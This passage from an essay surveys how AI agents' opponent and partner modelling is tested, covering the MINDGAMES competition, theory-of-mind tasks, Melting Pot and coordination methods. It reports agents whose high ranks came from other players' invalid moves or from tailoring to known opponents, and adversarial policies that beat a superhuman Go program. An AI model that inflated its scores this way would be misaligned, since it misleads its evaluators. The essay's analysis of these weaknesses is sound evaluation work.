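An agent can also win because the other players break the rules. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2025 in which 76 teams submitted 944 language-model agents to play four games against each other. The games were Codenames, in which a clue-giver uses one-word hints to guide a teammate to the right words on a board; the troop-dividing game Colonel Blotto; a three-player prisoner's dilemma with discussion; and Secret Mafia. The organisers recorded every invalid move, and the table shows how often these occurred in the final stage.

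| Game | Games with an error | What happens after an invalid move |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | The program plays "cooperate" instead |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | One retry, then the game ends |
| Codenames | 38.6% | An illegal clue ends the game at once |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | One retry, but the program silently corrects many errors |

The perfect record in the prisoner's dilemma is partly due to the game's lenient rules. These rules also affect the play, because an agent that always defects benefits whenever the program can't read the opponent's answer.

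The distortion was greatest in Secret Mafia. The top-ranked agent in the division for small models, from a team called RLGaming, played 130 games, and another player made an error in 129 of them. Other players' errors ended 61 of the games, while RLGaming's own errors ended four. If the remaining players win whenever somebody else's error ends a game, an agent with this record would win 72% of its games while winning only half of those that ran to the end. The top agents' games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with a normal length of 8 to 12, which left players little time to form suspicions about each other.

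RLGaming's rank is poor evidence that its agent was good at finding the Mafia, though it may still have been. Wang, Thöni and colleagues say the ranking in this game is better understood as a measure of robustness to other agents' failures. They suggest reading any leaderboard this way if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failed game ends before half its normal length.

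An agent's role also affected its results. One team reported that its agent won at least 88% of its games as Mafia but only 16% as a villager before the team improved it. In a six-player game with two Mafia members, an agent with those win rates would win 40% of its games overall. If it were Mafia in half of its games, it would win 52% with no change in ability. The organisers therefore recommend reporting results separately for each role.

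The organisers trust the rankings in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma more, because errors decided few or no games. But an agent can win without modelling its opponent if its developers trained it to play that game well. All the teams knew the three games in the competition's Generalization Track beforehand. One team, In2AI, trained a model with eight billion parameters on the competition's games, and it ranked ahead of an entry based on GPT-5. RLGaming reported that its trained agents relied too heavily on particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Wang, Thöni and colleagues warn that many of the trained agents seem to exploit the opponents they met in training and lack robust opponent modelling.

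For future tests, the organisers have released a fixed set of strong opponents that rarely break the rules in most of the games. This should reduce wins by default, and because the opponents don't change, researchers can compare agents tested months apart. But developers can also train against this small, public group, so the tailoring that won the Melting Pot contest could become a problem here too.

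### Stories with familiar answers

A language model's training data may include a test story, or thousands of similar ones. The best-known dispute about this began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could solve standard false-belief tasks. In one type of task, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what she believes is inside. The right answer is chocolate. Tomer Ullman then altered the stories in small ways that should change the answer. When he made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, a leading model still answered that she believed it contained chocolate.

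Ullman argued that failures like this should outweigh a high average on the original stories. A model can pass the standard version by memorising the usual answer, but one that understands the situation should also handle a transparent bag. However, a model can fail the altered story for other reasons. It may fail to infer that someone looking at a transparent bag can see what is inside, even if it would reason correctly about her beliefs once told what she had seen. The models in this dispute are also several generations old, but Ullman's method is still useful because a change that reverses the correct answer can expose a model that relies on the familiar one.

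Training data can have a similar problem. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that a model can reach up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks by exploiting accidental patterns, and that questions about beliefs are especially vulnerable. They warn that this gives a false impression of progress, because a model trained on such tasks may learn the pattern and nothing about other minds. They switched to four datasets without these shortcuts to find out what training adds.

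A shortcut can be very simple. Suppose a dataset has 100 stories in which somebody moves an object from a basket to a box. In 90 of them, the main character is out of the room during the move and will look for the object in the basket. In the other ten, she watches the move and will look in the box. A program that always answers "basket" gets 90% right without reading the stories. If the designer uses 50 stories of each kind, that program gets only 50% right, but one that checks whether she left the room still gets everything right. To detect the second program, the designer needs a story in which she leaves the room but watches the move through a window.

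Designers can run an equivalent check in games by reversing the payoffs, so that an agent repeating familiar advice about the game will give the wrong reply to the same opponent. Neutral names for the moves, like those Riemer and colleagues used, also help.

### Designs that lower scores

The same competition shows how a test can underestimate an agent's ability to model opponents. In Colonel Blotto, agents had to give their troop numbers in an exact bracketed format and stay within a budget. In the final stage, the organisers recorded 114 badly formatted answers and 11 illegal allocations. An agent that predicted exactly where its opponent would send troops could still lose by getting the format wrong twice.

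Codenames is a natural test of partner modelling, because a clue only works if the clue-giver correctly guesses how a teammate will interpret it. But one illegal clue loses the game. If each clue has a 5% chance of being illegal and an agent gives five clues per game, it will lose 23% of its games to illegal clues, however well it understands its teammate. One of the top three small-model agents, from team STARS, lost 17 of its 69 games (25%) this way. In the first stage of the competition, 85.4% of all Codenames games contained an error, so the results from that stage can't provide much evidence about partner modelling.

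Adding structure to an agent can also lower its score. One Secret Mafia team added a component for memory and deduction to its agent, and the win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger model, the same design won 45% of its games. A test that requires every agent to fill in a form about its opponents before each move could therefore put agents that were never trained to use one at a disadvantage.

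Some agents may score low because they are reluctant to deceive. Several teams found that their agents tended to avoid outright lies when playing as Mafia, which the organisers attribute to training that rewards truthfulness. A low score as Mafia therefore doesn't show whether an agent can't work out what the villagers believe or won't mislead them.

An agent may also score badly because it can't play the game at all. Melting Pot's learning agents get no written rules and have to learn from a small image of their surroundings. In the divided kitchen, all of them scored zero with familiar partners, and Leibo and colleagues concluded that these agents couldn't learn the game. Those scores don't show that the agents were unable to model a partner, because they hadn't learned the basic cooking task.

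One team in the 2023 contest blamed its poor result on mixing up two colour codes. In a game about growing berries, it planned for its players to turn blue so that they could recognise each other, but on the last day it discovered that it had swapped the codes for red and blue.

Designers also lower scores when they select tasks because models fail them, as Juneja and colleagues did when they built EnactToM. This can also distort comparisons between models. If the designer keeps only the tasks that one model failed, that model will look worse than an equally good one that failed different tasks. Rerunning the model on the selected tasks would help only if some of its failures were due to luck. A fairer comparison would also include tasks that the designer chose without looking at any model's results.

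A designer can test whether the format or the rules are causing a low score by keeping both the same and substituting a trivial opponent, such as RockBot. If an agent can't beat RockBot, its losses to a cleverer opponent in the same format aren't good evidence that it failed to work out that opponent's strategy. If it beats RockBot easily, the designer has more reason to attribute those losses to poor opponent modelling.

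### What narrow scenarios are good for

Testing agents with people in realistic situations has most of the same problems as testing them in artificial games, and the problems are harder to detect. A human partner may do most of the task unnoticed, and a negotiator may win because the other side made a mistake. Wang, Thöni and colleagues could measure the effect of errors in Secret Mafia only because a program had recorded every move and whether it was legal.

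In a small game, a designer can also change one thing at a time, as Leibo and colleagues did in Running With Scissors, the item-collecting version of rock-paper-scissors. In three scenarios, the opponent always specialises in one item, a different one in each scenario. In the fourth, the opponent is one of these three specialists, drawn at random, so the agent has to find out which one it is facing. The table gives average payoffs.

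| Opponent | Random agent | A3C | OPRE | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock specialist | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Paper specialist | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Scissors specialist | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| One of the three, drawn at random | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Each exploiter trained in the scenario it later played. Exploiters that always faced the same specialist could learn to collect the winning item without looking at their opponent, and they averaged about 0.38. The average fell to zero when the specialist varied. Leibo and colleagues say that exploiters sometimes fail in this game because the opponents are strong, but these are the same specialists that the other exploiters beat. The exploiter probably failed because it never learnt to find out which specialist it was facing. A designer who saw only the first three rows could easily credit the exploiters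 with this ability, which the fourth row suggests they lacked.

OPRE's scores are much lower but more impressive in one respect, because OPRE didn't train against these specialists and didn't know which one it would meet. A fixed choice of item would have averaged about zero across the three, so OPRE's small positive payoffs against all of them suggest that it was responding to its opponents to some extent.

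Designers of artificial opponents also know how those opponents will behave, and therefore what a good response would be. In one Melting Pot game, players harvest apples in rooms with two entrances, and defending a room takes two players who trust each other to guard one entrance each. No agent could reliably do this when Leibo and colleagues built the scenarios, so the researchers trained the background players with a penalty for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. These players learnt to stay on their own side, guard the nearest entrance and leave the apples on the other side alone. They have no concept of trust, but they are reliable partners for an agent that has one, so the designers could test for an ability they didn't yet know how to produce.

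Narrow tests can show why a score is high or low. In a chemistry game where players have to keep two cycles of reactions running, OPRE averaged 237.9 with its training partners and between 138.6 and 177.6 with various strangers. When Leibo and colleagues filled every position with copies of a single OPRE agent, the average fell to 1.5. Some of the agents had learnt one specialised job and relied on other players to do the rest, though the earlier scores suggested that they worked well with others.

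## What "general" can mean, and what theory rules out

The argument's fourth premise is that an agent that models its opponents in the tested scenarios would also do so with other opponents and in other games. If "other opponents" means every possible opponent, this is false of any agent anyone could build. A weaker version can be true, but it must specify the opponents and games it covers.

### Four kinds of generality

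An agent can be general over opponents, over games, over both, or over depth of reasoning. The counting agent is slightly general over opponents, because it beats any opponent that repeats one move. A negotiator who learns that a rival is impatient, and uses this when they next bargain over something else, is somewhat general over games. An assistant that helps a stranger with an unfamiliar task needs to be general over both.

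Depth is the number of layers of "she thinks that I think" that an agent can handle. It is one of the ways opponents differ, but it needs separate tests, because adding more opponents of the same depth doesn't show whether an agent can model deeper ones. A 2-ToM agent could beat thousands of 0-ToM and 1-ToM players and still have no correct model of another 2-ToM agent.

### Regret over a stated range

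Riemer and colleagues' regret compares an agent with the best response to one opponent in one game. Averaging it over a stated mix of games and opponents gives a measure of generality:

*R*_D(π) = Σ_{g,o} *D*(*g*, *o*) [*V*\*(*g*, *o*) − *V*(π, *g*, *o*)] / *c*_g

Here *D*(*g*, *o*) is the probability of meeting opponent *o* in game *g*, *V* is the average payoff per round of the agent π, and *V*\* is what the best response would earn. Dividing by *c*_g, the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs, puts all games on the same scale. (The examples below each use a single set of payoffs, so they leave this step out.)

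Premise 4 is that regret over the new cases is not much higher than regret over the familiar ones. The gap between the two is only meaningful alongside the regret itself. The equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors has a regret of one point per round against every fixed-move opponent, familiar or not, so its gap is zero even though it does not model its opponents.

The choice of *D* can also decide which agent looks more general. The counting agent's regret per round is about 0.01 against an opponent that repeats a randomly drawn move and 1.33 against one that cycles. The equilibrium player's is 1 against both, so the counting agent has lower average regret if fewer than three quarters of the opponents cycle.

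This measure can be unfair because the best response is chosen with knowledge of the opponent, whereas an agent may have no safe way to find out which opponent it faces. Suppose one opponent plays Rock for the rest of the match if the agent opens with Paper, and otherwise plays at random. A second opponent plays Rock for the rest of the match if the agent opens with Scissors, and otherwise plays at random. No agent can do well against both, because its first move can trigger only one of them. In such cases, a fairer benchmark is the best average score possible for an agent that doesn't know which opponent it has met.

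### Passing three cells and failing the fourth

Suppose every warehouse has two shelves, with signs that show what is on each, and a robot earns a point whenever it avoids the shelf a worker is heading for. The robot knows one worker, Ann, who always fetches tools. It also knows one warehouse, where 95% of people who turn left at the entrance go to the left-hand shelf and 95% of those who turn right go to the right-hand shelf. The table gives the robot's expected regret on a single trip.

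| | Familiar warehouse | New warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 |
| A new worker | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the new warehouse, the robot reads the signs and predicts that Ann will go to the tools. In the familiar warehouse, it predicts which shelf a new worker will go to from the direction she turns. With a new worker in a new warehouse, it doesn't know what she wants or what her turn means, so it has to guess.

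A designer who changed the worker and the warehouse separately would have found regret of at most 0.05 and might have expected about the same when both changed. Average regret is 0.14 if the four cells are equally common, but 0.36 if 70% of trips involve a new worker in a new warehouse and each of the other cells accounts for 10%. A robot that used inverse planning could also pass the fourth cell, because it could work out from a map which shelf each turn leads to.

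### No agent predicts everyone

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a short proof that no method of prediction works against every opponent. In the proof, the opponent chooses between Left and Right each round, and the predictor can be any rule that turns the history of play into a probability of Left. If the opponent goes Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of one half or less, and Right otherwise, the rule is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

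The same construction works for payoffs. For any seeker in the two-place hide-and-seek game, a hider can go wherever that seeker is less likely to look, so the seeker averages at most zero. This hider never randomises, so a different seeker programmed with the hider's rule would find it every time. The original seeker's regret is therefore at least 1 per round. Anyone with a working copy of the original seeker could program this hider.

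Averaging over all possible opponents doesn't help either. Suppose the designer picks a rock-paper-scissors opponent uniformly from all strategies that never randomise. The opponent's move after one history is unrelated to its move after any other, so its past play gives no information about its next move. Every agent averages a score of zero and a regret of 1 per round. Opponent modelling is only possible if some opponents are more likely than others.

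### Learning with a grain of truth

The main positive result comes from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993). In its model, players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, and choose the best response to their beliefs about the others' strategies. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, Bayesian updating eventually leads to accurate predictions, and play comes to resemble an equilibrium. Beliefs that give the true strategies any positive probability meet this condition, and economists say that such beliefs contain a grain of truth.

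The reason is easiest to see with an opponent that never randomises. Suppose the agent gives the opponent's true strategy a prior probability of one in a thousand. Whenever the agent gave the opponent's actual move at most a 50% chance, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of the true strategy. That probability never falls, because the true strategy predicts every move correctly. It can't exceed one, so it can double at most nine times. The agent can therefore give the actual move a chance of 50% or less in at most nine rounds, however long the match lasts.

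This result covers only the prediction of moves that actually happen, and predicting those correctly isn't enough for low regret. Suppose an agent has defected in the prisoner's dilemma and its partner has defected ever since. The agent thinks its partner is probably a "grim trigger" player, which never forgives a defection, and gives a small probability to Tit-for-Tat, which is what the partner is actually playing. If the agent is confident or impatient enough, it will keep defecting. It then predicts every move correctly but loses 3 points per round, when it could reduce the loss to 1 by cooperating.

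### When both players optimise

The grain of truth is hard to guarantee when the opponent is also learning and optimising. Nachbar (1997) shows that in many repeated games, players with suitably diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

The working paper gives a simple example using matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player believes that the other always plays Heads, always plays Tails, or tosses a fair coin, and gives some probability to each. The obvious plan for the matcher is to observe the other player's first move and copy it from then on. The other player's obvious plan is to play the opposite of the matcher's first move from then on. Neither plan is one of the three strategies the players considered possible.

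If both open with Heads, the matcher keeps playing Heads and the other player switches to Tails for good. The matcher then loses every round, and its beliefs allow it to explain this only as the result of its opponent tossing a coin. The Bayesian agent in rock-paper-scissors failed in the same way against the opponent that switched to Scissors.

Adding the two plans to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best response to the longer list is even more complicated. Adding every strategy doesn't work either, since nobody can learn to predict all of them. Nachbar proves this for any list that meets certain conditions. For example, the list must not depend on the payoffs, must include trivial variants of its strategies (such as swapping Heads and Tails), and must include at least one strategy that doesn't randomise. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and Battle of the Sexes, no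 beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy on such a list and find a best response on it. The same holds in other games where no strategy is always at least as good as the rest, provided the players are impatient enough. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) later generalised the result.

A weaker learning requirement can avoid the theorem's conclusion. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy on the list. Under this requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. The theorem is therefore a bigger obstacle for a claim about rivals than for one about partners.

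### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) reaches a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs or how they learn. In its version of matching pennies, the prizes are snacks and drinks, and neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each one. The players see each other's moves but never each other's payoffs.

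Suppose A predicts that B will play Tails, and therefore plays Tails to match. If B is good at predicting A, she expects this and plays Heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. If B thinks A has a 12.7% chance of playing Heads, for example, she will randomise only if her payoffs make Heads and Tails exactly equally good at that probability.

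That has a probability of zero. There are 1,048,576 possible histories of ten rounds, so B can have at most that many different forecasts in round 11, while her tastes can vary continuously. So in almost every round, somebody predicts badly. This sketch assumes that the players care only about the current round, but Foster and Young also prove the result for players who plan ahead. They show that in two-player zero-sum games where every equilibrium uses all the moves, at least one player never learns to predict the other, with probability one, as long as the uncertainty about payoffs is small.

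The proof relies on perfect rationality, since a player that sometimes chose a slightly worse move could randomise without being exactly indifferent. No existing AI agent is perfectly rational, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. It does show that when two strong agents play a game like this, one may predict the other badly because of the game itself, even if it reasons well. Matches against scripted programs are different, because a program that ignores its own payoffs has no reason to change its behaviour when the agent learns to predict it.

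### A class of agents that can model each other

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proposed a very large class of strategies in which optimising players can still give each other's strategies some probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) says that the earlier paper did not correctly formulate or prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and provides one. Its class contains every strategy a computer program can carry out, along with the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class.

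If two programs each try to simulate the other, neither ever finishes. The solution is to give all players access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what any program will probably do, including programs that use the oracle. A program could try to contradict the oracle by asking which of two moves it is more likely to make and then making the other. The oracle avoids this by answering at random, so that both moves are equally likely.

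This randomness is also why the earlier theorems don't apply to the class. Nachbar's conditions require a list with randising strategies to contain suitable non-random ones too, and this class doesn't. Foster and Young's argument depends on payoffs that can be any real number, which the new setting doesn't allow. The oracle can also make the values of two moves exactly equal, so rational players can randomise.

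Wyeth and colleagues also cover the hardest of the four cells, in which an agent knows neither the game nor its opponents. Their agents use Thompson sampling. They pick one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, act as if it were true for a while, and then pick again. In any game a computer can run, the probability that such an agent plays close to a best response approaches one.

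The guarantee has three limitations. First, the strategies are only "limit-computable", so a program can produce better and better approximations to them but can never determine how close they are. Second, all the players have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify in the real world, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Third, the guarantee is about the distant future, and it compares the agent with the best response from the current round onwards. An agent that provoked a grim trigger partner in round one could therefore satisfy it by defecting forever.

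### Naming the range

Nobody should expect an agent to model every opponent, so anyone who claims generality has to specify which opponents and games the claim covers, how common each is, how long the agent has to learn, and how much regret is acceptable. A claim with these limits can still be very broad.

There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rock-paper-scissors opponents that never randomise and whose move depends only on the previous round, because each has three possible first moves and three possible replies to each of the nine possible previous rounds. An agent that remembers how its opponent responded to each previous round has to guess at most ten times, and it wins all the remaining rounds. Its expected regret in a 100-round match is therefore at most 10 points against any of these opponents, including the tens of thousands that nobody has tested. The guarantee doesn't extend to opponents that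 remember two rounds, or to other games.

This agent is simple enough for a proof. No comparable proof exists for a language model, so a claim about one has to rely on tests with opponents and games drawn from the range the claim covers. Albrecht and Stone list assumptions that would help define such a range, including assumptions about whether opponents randomise, whether their behaviour changes, and whether several opponents act independently or coordinate.

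### Whether people meet this standard

People can't predict everyone, yet few would deny that they have a general ability to understand others, so it may seem unfair to ask more of an AI agent. Research on adults gives this argument some support. According to *Socio-demographic and political predictors of Theory of Mind in adulthood*, tests of adults' theory of mind typically don't correlate well with each other, which suggests that they may measure different things. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* describes a growing consensus that the usual concept is too vague, and assumes that there are several varieties of theory of mind. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, write that researchers still debate whether it is a single thing.

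The reply is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't support premise 4. If people's scores on one test poorly predict their scores on another, then inferring a person's general ability from a single score is risky too.

Weak correlations also don't prove that people lack a general ability. Unreliable tests lower correlations. If only half the variation in each of two tests reflects real differences between people, the scores would correlate at 0.5 even if the underlying abilities were perfectly correlated. If nearly every adult scores above 90% on both tests, the small remaining differences may be unrelated even though everyone has the ability. A correlation across people measures whether the same people do better on both tests, while premise 4 is about how one agent will do in new cases.

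The belief that people understand others comes mainly from long experience of people dealing with strangers in unfamiliar situations, not from tests. A widely used AI assistant builds up a similar record, but usually nobody knows what the best response to each user would have been, so its regret is hard to estimate. A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same opponents and games. Sohail and colleagues did this with the inspection game, where people and GPT-5 scored about the same.

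## Transfer to new opponents and to new games

No agent can do well against every opponent, but one could still do well against many unfamiliar opponents and in many unfamiliar games. Researchers test this by changing the other players, the game, or both after training. Agents trained only with copies of themselves in one setting often do badly after even a small change, while those trained with varied partners or in varied settings do better, at least when the new cases resemble those seen in training.

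### New opponents in a familiar game

Melting Pot, a test suite by Leibo and colleagues, keeps the game the same and changes only the opponents. The networks stay fixed during the test, so the agents carry nothing over from one match to the next. They do remember earlier events in a match, which usually lasts 1,000 steps, so they can still adapt to an unfamiliar opponent while playing.

In "resident" scenarios, the focal agents outnumber the strangers and have to keep cooperating with each other even if the strangers try to exploit them. In "visitor" scenarios, the strangers are the majority, and the focal agent often has to notice and follow their conventions. Some strangers also react to the focal agents. In Clean Up, for example, one of them cleans the river only if other players are cleaning.

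Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents for each of their 21 games because what an agent sees and can do may differ between games.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. In games that weren't purely competitive, they also trained "prosocial" versions, which learned from the group's average payoff instead of their own. The prosocial agents did worse overall in the tests. In Stag Hunt and in Melting Pot's version of Battle of the Sexes, prosocial A3C and OPRE scored about as well in training as the ordinary versions, but their scores were closer to those of random play when they were paired with strangers. The researchers explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

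A stag hunt shows why training didn't prevent this. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 points each. A player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. An agent that always hunts stag gets 4 with a copy of itself, and so does an agent that starts towards the stag but switches to hare if its partner does, so their training scores are identical. With a partner that always hunts hare, the first agent gets nothing and the second gets 2.

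The observant agent's score also halves, although it plays as well as possible, so a lower score in testing than in training doesn't always mean that an agent transfers poorly. Developers need to compare the test score with what the best response to the unfamiliar players would earn. The scores of Melting Pot's exploiters are only a rough estimate of that.

Prosocial training did help in Clean Up, where only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. But Leibo and colleagues trained each kind of agent only once per game, so some of these differences could come from a lucky or unlucky training run. *Melting Pot 2.0* repeats each run three times and expands the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

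### Equally skilled strangers

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, compared familiar and unfamiliar partners more directly. In one of their games, four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and earn the most by going to four different goals. The agents can divide the goals in 24 ways, and those that train together tend to settle on one. The researchers tested each agent with copies of itself and with partners trained separately with the same method from different random seeds.

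| Training method | With copies | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (IPPO) | 990 | 77 |
| Fictitious co-play (FCP) | 987 | 236 |
| Partly random partners (E3T) | 990 | 131 |
| State blocking (SBC) | 982 | 957 |

Unfamiliar rules and lack of skill can't explain why the score fell by more than 90%, because the self-play agents knew the game and their new partners were equally skilled. Every agent could also see the whole grid, so it could have watched where the others were heading and gone elsewhere. It had never needed to in training, because its partners always followed the same convention.

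FCP trains an agent with self-play partners saved at different stages of their training. SBC, the researchers' own method, penalizes partners for approaching certain positions, which forces them to find different ways of doing the task. The main agent then practises with these partners and with copies of itself.

The comparison somewhat favours SBC, because its new partners were other SBC agents, which were also flexible, while the self-play agents played with partners as rigid as themselves. But Kang and colleagues report that SBC also did best with partners trained by other methods.

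SBC includes a module that predicts the partner's next action. In one layout of a cooking game, removing this module lowered the score with new partners from 168 to 142, while removing the specially trained partners lowered it to 38. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising with varied partners, which an agent can learn from without explicitly predicting their actions.

### The Go defeats

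Go programs are an older example of failure against new opponents. Tony Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The adversary usually won, even though human amateurs could beat it. Researchers have since trained such programs against the attacks and changed their networks. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still beat the programs.

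KataGo was given the rules of Go and was extremely strong, so its defeats show that a program with an excellent record against ordinary opponents can still lose to an odd one. They are weaker evidence about opponent modelling because KataGo, like Pluribus, looks for moves that are good against anyone, and an exact equilibrium strategy for Go would have no such weakness. The adversary also came from a search for KataGo's mistakes. A program can have low average regret against the opponents it normally meets and very high regret against one built to beat it, so a developer has to decide whether her agent is likely to face people who look for its weaknesses.

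### New layouts

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varies the setting rather than the partner. Its method, CEC, trains an agent with copies of itself on a new, randomly generated layout in every episode.

The first test used a simple task in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score by standing on different green squares. If the layout never changes, copies of an agent can agree that red goes up and blue goes down, which fails with a partner that learned the reverse. When the squares and starting positions keep changing, this habit is much less useful, and the agents have more reason to pay attention to each other.

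The researchers tested CEC on a standard layout it hadn't trained on, with partners from other training runs. It scored 0.931, while a player that responded perfectly to its partner would have scored 0.955. Self-play agents did badly with new partners even though they had trained on this layout. FCP did better than self-play on that layout but failed once the squares moved.

CEC did much worse when the researchers added a second pair of squares in another colour, which created four ways to score instead of two. Its score with new partners fell to 0.404 on the standard layout and 0.446 on new ones. Both scores are less than half of those in the simpler task, though Jha and colleagues call the reduction slight. CEC still beat the method that trains with a population of partners, which scored 0.251 on the standard layout and 0.005 on new ones.

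Their larger experiment used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. A program makes new kitchens by taking the walls from one of five standard kitchens, moving the pots, ingredients and serving points, and sometimes rotating the whole kitchen. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers kept the five standard kitchens out of CEC's training, while the other methods trained separately in each one.

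FCP and E3T scored zero in 100 new kitchens. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned sequences such as moving to the third cell from the left, rather than how to make soup. In the standard kitchens, CEC had a higher average score with new partners than the methods trained there. More practice in one kitchen raised CEC's scores in the standard kitchens further but lowered them in new ones.

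All of these kitchens have the same rules, controls and recipe, and the generated ones have the same walls as the standard five. Success across them therefore shows transfer between variants of one game. This is evidence against the idea that agents can only memorise routes, but a claim about new games in general would need tests on games with different rules.

### What people thought of CEC

Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with the agents in the two hardest standard kitchens. CEC scored higher than self-play and FCP but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. But the participants rated the CEC agents the most adaptive, least frustrating and most enjoyable to play with.

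CEC had the fewest collisions, and the researchers noticed that it was good at getting out of people's way. They think it may have learned a general norm of avoiding others. An agent that gives way to everybody can seem considerate without predicting what anyone will do, just as an agent can score well with a strategy that suits every opponent. E3T has a network for predicting its partner, yet people found it less adaptive than CEC. These ratings are a good reason to prefer CEC as a partner but only weak evidence that it models people.

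CEC's advantage over FCP may also be less reliable than the original results suggest. When Kang and colleagues tested both with new partners, CEC did worse than FCP in three of the four standard kitchens with full results in their main comparison. Extra practice for FCP can't explain the reversal, because they gave it 30 million training steps, a hundredth of what Jha and colleagues gave it. The studies also used different numbers of training runs, and neither identifies the cause of the disagreement.

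### New partners in new layouts

An early attempt to train an agent with both varied partners and varied layouts did worse than varying the layouts alone. Jha and colleagues combined CEC with E3T, so that the agent trained in many kitchens with a partner that acted randomly about half the time. The combination averaged 28 in the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for CEC alone. They suggest that the noisy partners made learning harder and that the agent may have needed a larger network and more training.

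Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had more success with Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP), described in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six partners by self-play across many layouts and kept early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a new agent with this fixed group, again across many layouts. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game from its past observations and its own next action. Because the next state depends on what the partner does, predicting it well requires some information about the partner.

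The researchers tested CECP in a foraging task in which two agents score when they stay at the same one of two goals. Like the warehouse example, the test covered all four combinations of familiar and new partners and settings. Every method did well when the partner and setting were both familiar. Self-play and FCP failed when the goals moved. CEC still worked with new goal positions but lost points with new partners, and when both were new, it scored about half as much as CECP.

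CEC's drop is surprising because it had done well with new partners in the task with two green squares. In that task the agents have to separate, whereas in foraging they have to meet. The published results don't show whether this difference mattered, but they do show that practice in varied layouts isn't always enough for an agent to coordinate with strangers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents trained by self-play can form their own conventions even when the layout keeps changing.

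In Overcooked, CECP beat CEC with new partners in both the standard kitchens and 100 new ones. The researchers then had 73 people each play with six kinds of agent in one of two standard kitchens. CECP earned the highest average score, although four of its five competitors had trained in those kitchens and it had not. Participants also rated it more adaptive and less frustrating than the others.

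These competitors didn't include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the earlier study, or SBC, which Kang and colleagues found did better with people than CEC in all five standard kitchens. CECP also needs far more training than CEC. Its final agent and CEC each trained for three billion steps, but CECP's six partners took another 18 billion. Jha and colleagues report that CEC was still improving after three billion steps, so it might have closed some of the gap with a similar amount of training.

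### Whether CECP models its partner

The evidence of partner modelling is better for CECP than for CEC. Zhang and colleagues could tell from CECP's internal memory whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and their accuracy improved as the episode went on. They couldn't do this with CEC. CECP seems to have inferred its partner's skill from interaction, as premise 3 requires.

CECP also acted differently with different partners. In one situation, it is holding an onion that it can add to a nearby pot containing one onion or to another containing two, and a soup needs three. With a well-trained partner, CECP usually uses the nearby pot, apparently predicting that the partner will add the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it more often finishes the soup itself.

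To check that such examples weren't isolated, the researchers looked at situations that occurred with partners of every skill level and measured how much CECP's choice depended on who the partner was. They then shuffled the partners' skill labels and measured again. The dependence was significantly stronger with the correct labels for every CECP agent in every standard kitchen.

This is still a correlation, because weak and strong partners create different histories, and CECP's memory could reflect something in those histories other than skill. A stronger test would change the part of the memory that encodes skill and check whether CECP chooses another pot. Removing the prediction task lowered CECP's scores with new partners, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why the task helps. They also say that the memory captures broad skill and not a particular partner's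 intentions.

CECP also predicted people's movements better than chance. The participants it classified as being at the level of a late-stage partner had reported more experience with Overcooked, on average, than the other participants. Its model of others therefore works to some extent on people, although it never trained with any.

CECP's success doesn't seem to come from having more varied training partners. Its partners scored 0.30 on a measure of how much their choices differ in the same situation, while those used by CoMeDi, one of the methods CECP beat, scored 0.43. However, the measure also counts differences in behaviour that don't matter to a partner.

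### The Concordia contest

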